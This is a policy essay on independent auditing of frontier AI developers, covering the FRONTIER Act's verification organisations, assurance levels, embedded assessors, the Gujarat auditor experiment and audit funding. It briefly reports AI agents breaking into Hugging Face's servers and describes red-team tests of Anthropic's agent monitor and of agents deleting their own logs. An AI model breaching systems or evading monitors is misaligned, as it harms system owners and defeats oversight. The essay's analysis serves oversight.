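"Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and write minimum requirements for the frameworks. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. It must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes before the government sees the findings.

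The bill sets a timetable for what follows:

- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it has acted or will act on the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion.

The developer only has to describe what it intends to do within the fourteen days, which would be too short to retrain a model or build a new test. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report it. If the IVO concludes that a catastrophic risk is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that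 a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations.

The acceptance criterion is the weakest part. The IVO must decide whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose it estimates a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes if its expected benefits are $60 billion. An aircraft manufacturer can't offset a higher crash rate with cheaper tickets. The developer would probably also supply the estimate of benefits, and the people exposed to the disaster may not be the ones who gain.

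| | What the developer writes | What the auditor checks | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | A public framework, and a report before each major release | Whether the developer complies | The developer | The state Attorney General, who can seek fines |
| Federal bill, compliance audit | A public framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Whether the developer follows it | The developer | The US Attorney General and participating state ones, who can seek fines |
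| Federal bill, IVO assessment | The same framework, and a reply to each assessment | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs | The Under Secretary, who can order more assessments, and the Secretary, who can suspend a model |
| White House accord | Standards for its own controls | Whether the controls work | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |

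The federal bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit rules on catastrophic risks. If Congress passed it in 2027, it could displace the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who tests a chatbot for three weeks and one who spends three years inside the company might both report finding no serious problems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

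| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can establish | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor tests one system from outside and sees a few internal documents | The system has no glaring problems. The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. The auditor gets partial access to the inside of models, samples of training logs, safety cases, and interviews across the company | The company was not careless or selective with its results in the areas examined. A determined fraud could still escape | $1 million or more |
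| AAL-3, high | Several years. The auditor has full access to all models, monitors changes continuously, and may examine anything | The company is not concealing anything major, unless it has compromised the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident records and inspect sites at short notice | The company is not deceiving the auditors, even if it has great resources and tries hard | Several million dollars a year |

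The levels become more demanding partly because an auditor's accurate finding about one system can be wrong for the company as a whole. For example, an auditor might confirm that a public chatbot refuses to help with hacking, while the company's engineers use a version without that safeguard. The company might also connect the audited chatbot to a new tool the following week. At AAL-2, auditors begin to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, and at AAL-3 everything the company does is presumed to be in scope.

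Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and governments invested heavily in the methods. The cost figures are loose estimates, but even the highest is small for a company that spends billions.

An AAL-2 audit might catch a product switch like PIP's if the company was clumsy, but catching a careful company would probably take an AAL-3 audit. Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the company pay an AAL-3 auditor. Under the Illinois law, the federal bill and the White House accord, the developer hires the auditor, so those audits could not reach AAL-3 however much access the developer gave.

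### Assessors inside the company

Developers increasingly use their best models for their own research, and an outsider testing the public product would not see this use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent assessors in the developer's offices and giving them access similar to that of employees who assess the same risks.

METR first tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face's servers. This visit was less satisfactory because the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access data from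 the affected infrastructure. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both visits were too short and narrow to show what permanent assessors would achieve, but the weaknesses found at Anthropic suggest that even limited access can be very useful. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement.

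Charnock and colleagues want assessors to start by examining whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its internal agents, whether those agents can get around their security restrictions, and whether the models are aligned. An assessor could, for instance, have an agent try to delete its own logs, then check whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether anybody follows it up. The assessor could not learn the latter from a company's written description of its monitoring.

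They recommend that assessors work continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would disclose whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions. These terms are better than those of METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports in early 2026, when Anthropic could veto publication. Serious problems would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company still did not fix them.

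The developer's main worry is that assessors will see trade secrets by accident. Supervision, restrictions on what assessors can take off the premises, and waiting periods before they may join a competitor would all reduce this risk. Outsiders should worry that assessors who work alongside the staff every day will come to share the staff's views. Partly for this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves the inspectors it stations full-time at nuclear plants after at most seven years. It also pays them itself. An embedded assessor whose contract depends on the developer would have the access needed for a strong audit but not the independence.

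### Whether developers will choose lenient auditors

Suppose three auditors would find a serious fault in a company's safeguards 90, 70 and 30 per cent of the time. A developer that mainly wants a clean report will hire the third. The other two lose business and have a reason to become less thorough. The federal bill's ban on fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access, as Brundage and colleagues observe.

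The risk of losing its reputation does not always stop an auditor from approving bad books. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's books despite that risk, and the accounting firm collapsed after the fraud came out. The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen to show that auditors have a reputation to protect, which is the usual defence of letting developers pay them. In 2002 Congress created a public board to set standards for auditors of listed companies and inspect their work, because it did not trust reputation alone.

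Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment there with the state's environmental regulator and published it as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a different system, which ran for two years:

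- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant.
- Independent engineers visited some plants again, soon after the audit, and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant had not hired them. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than a few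 dishonest firms, caused the false reports.

The plants also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants differ), and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Plants had a good reason to do this because the regulator could close any that broke the limits badly. In 2015, Gujarat changed its rules to make random assignment permanent.

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all the changes together. AI developers could perhaps go on choosing their auditors if the re-checks produced most of the effect, but re-checks alone would achieve less than hoped if random assignment mattered most.

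### How far the Gujarat result carries over to AI

An AI company that hires its own auditor creates the same incentive as a chemical plant that does, and there is little reason to think that AI auditors are naturally more honest than Indian environmental engineers. The remedies, however, are harder to apply to AI companies.

Some claims about AI can be re-checked, just as an engineer can check a chimney reading with a second probe. If a developer reports that its monitor caught 95 of 100 staged attacks, a second team can stage another 100 and compare the results. But no instrument measures whether a safety framework is adequate, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to build. Two honest IVOs could therefore disagree, and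 a re-check would not show which had been too lenient. Re-checks should work much better for the compliance audits than for the IVOs' judgements. The federal bill allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and the Under Secretary would be wise to do this at random, not only after an incident.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many audit firms, whereas six companies signed the White House accord. According to Brundage and colleagues, only a few hundred people worldwide were evaluating the safety of frontier AI full time, and METR had between 21 and 50 staff. If only three organisations could audit a frontier developer, each developer would get any given auditor about every third year, and they would all soon know each other. Random assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing an auditor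 that had written a critical report, which is its most important benefit.

Central payment is the easiest element to adopt. The federal bill defines a very large developer as one that has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. A levy of 0.1 per cent on that spending would raise about $3.3 million a year from each such company, enough for three AAL-2 audits at the lower end of the estimated cost, or perhaps one AAL-3 audit. The government could pay the auditors from the levy without spending public money.

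Developers could object that a central body might send them an auditor who knows nothing about their systems or cannot keep secrets. The government could address most of this objection by drawing the auditor at random from a short list of candidates with the right skills and clearances. It could also let the developer reject one for a stated conflict of interest.

### Licensing and public auditors

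The FRONTIER Act's main protection against leniency is the IVO's licence. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer failed to act. This exception gives an IVO a good reason to report its doubts in writing.

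But the threat works only if the failure becomes visible, and catastrophic risks may stay invisible until it is too late. The bill also rules out most lawsuits. An IVO could be sued for wilful misconduct in cases of death or serious injury, but not for an ordinary mistake that contributed to a catastrophe. Some protection is probably necessary, because one disaster could bankrupt any auditor and few organisations would take that risk. Still, patients with PIP implants could at least sue the notified body for negligence. Without that possibility, IVOs would be held to account almost entirely through their licences, and developers could still pick the most lenient licensed IVO.

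Brundage and colleagues proposed a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron. It would set standards, examine finished audits and withdraw credentials. This would provide re-checks like those in Gujarat without changing how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence about the alternatives, but they wanted progress on this by the end of 2026. The White House accord's deadline for companies to hire their own auditors is also the end of 2026.

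The government could instead audit developers itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American auditing regimes, including those for nuclear power and the life sciences, to find out when public bodies rather than private firms do the audits. They concluded that the public sector should be directly involved when the risks are severe, the auditor needs very sensitive information, and safety claims are expensive to verify. All three conditions apply to the most advanced AI models.

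They therefore recommend public auditors for safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance, security and tests from outside the model, where methods are more established. The federal bill does nearly the reverse. It leaves its hardest question, whether a company's safeguards are adequate, to private IVOs and involves the government only in emergencies.

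A comparison of nine industries can help estimate how many staff public auditing needs, but it cannot show that auditing made any of those industries safer, since nuclear plants and drug factories differ in many other ways. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of people. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart had substantially less. A public auditor without enough people delegates the work to the industry, as the FAA did with Boeing.

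A public auditor can still charge the developer. Companies that apply for reactor licences pay the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by the hour, but they cannot choose their reviewers or go to another regulator. Taking money from the audited company is much less harmful when the company cannot choose who receives it, as is also the case with the notified bodies that the European Commission selects.

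Political pressure is a separate danger, because an administration that wants AI companies to police themselves might not let its own auditors be strict. The federal bill places the Under Secretary inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. A body with its own budget and fixed terms for its leaders would be better protected from such pressure.

### Letting insurers pay

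Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues consider them natural employers of auditors. American insurers set a precedent in the 19th century when they began inspecting steam boilers because they had to pay for explosions.

This could work well for common, moderate losses, such as an AI agent that corrupts a customer's database. It works badly for catastrophes, because an insurance policy has a limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, a catastrophe would cost society $100 billion, and a thorough audit reduces the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The audit saves the insurer an average of $1 million a year (0.001 × $1 billion) and saves society $100 million. If the audit costs $3 million, the insurer has no financial reason to buy it, although the benefit to society would be more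 than 30 times the cost.

The developer also chooses its insurer, and may prefer one that asks few questions. Some insurers may exclude AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers can do this. Governments could also require AI companies that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. Insurance would then pay for some useful audits, but a public levy is a better way to fund audits of catastrophic risk.

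### Whether companies act on outside evaluations

An honest audit accomplishes little if the company ignores it. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) studied what happened after an earlier audit publicly named three companies whose software misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. They retested those three companies and also tested two that the first audit had not covered.

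| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released improved versions within about seven months. The other two companies' systems still had large errors, so they had apparently learned little from the public criticism of their competitors. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, and the faults were easy to fix and easy for the press to explain. A frontier developer might respond less readily to a finding that would delay a major release by three months.

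Companies respond less to an audit law when it leaves them room to avoid it. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish a bias audit, but employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law and how many were exempt. The Illinois law and the federal bill avoid this particular problem by using revenue and spending thresholds, which are much harder to dispute.

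METR's experience is more encouraging, since Anthropic corrected its reports several times after METR asked questions. But correcting a report takes much less work than changing a model, and Anthropic had volunteered for the review. Charnock and colleagues want every developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports.

The FRONTIER Act comes close to this but keeps the developer's reply private. The public would see a redacted version of the IVO's assessment, including its recommendations. The developer's reply and the IVO's opinion of it would go to the Under Secretary and be exempt from freedom of information requests. Readers would learn that a company had a serious weakness but not whether the company had fixed it. Congress could require the developer to publish its reply beside the assessment, with the same redactions.
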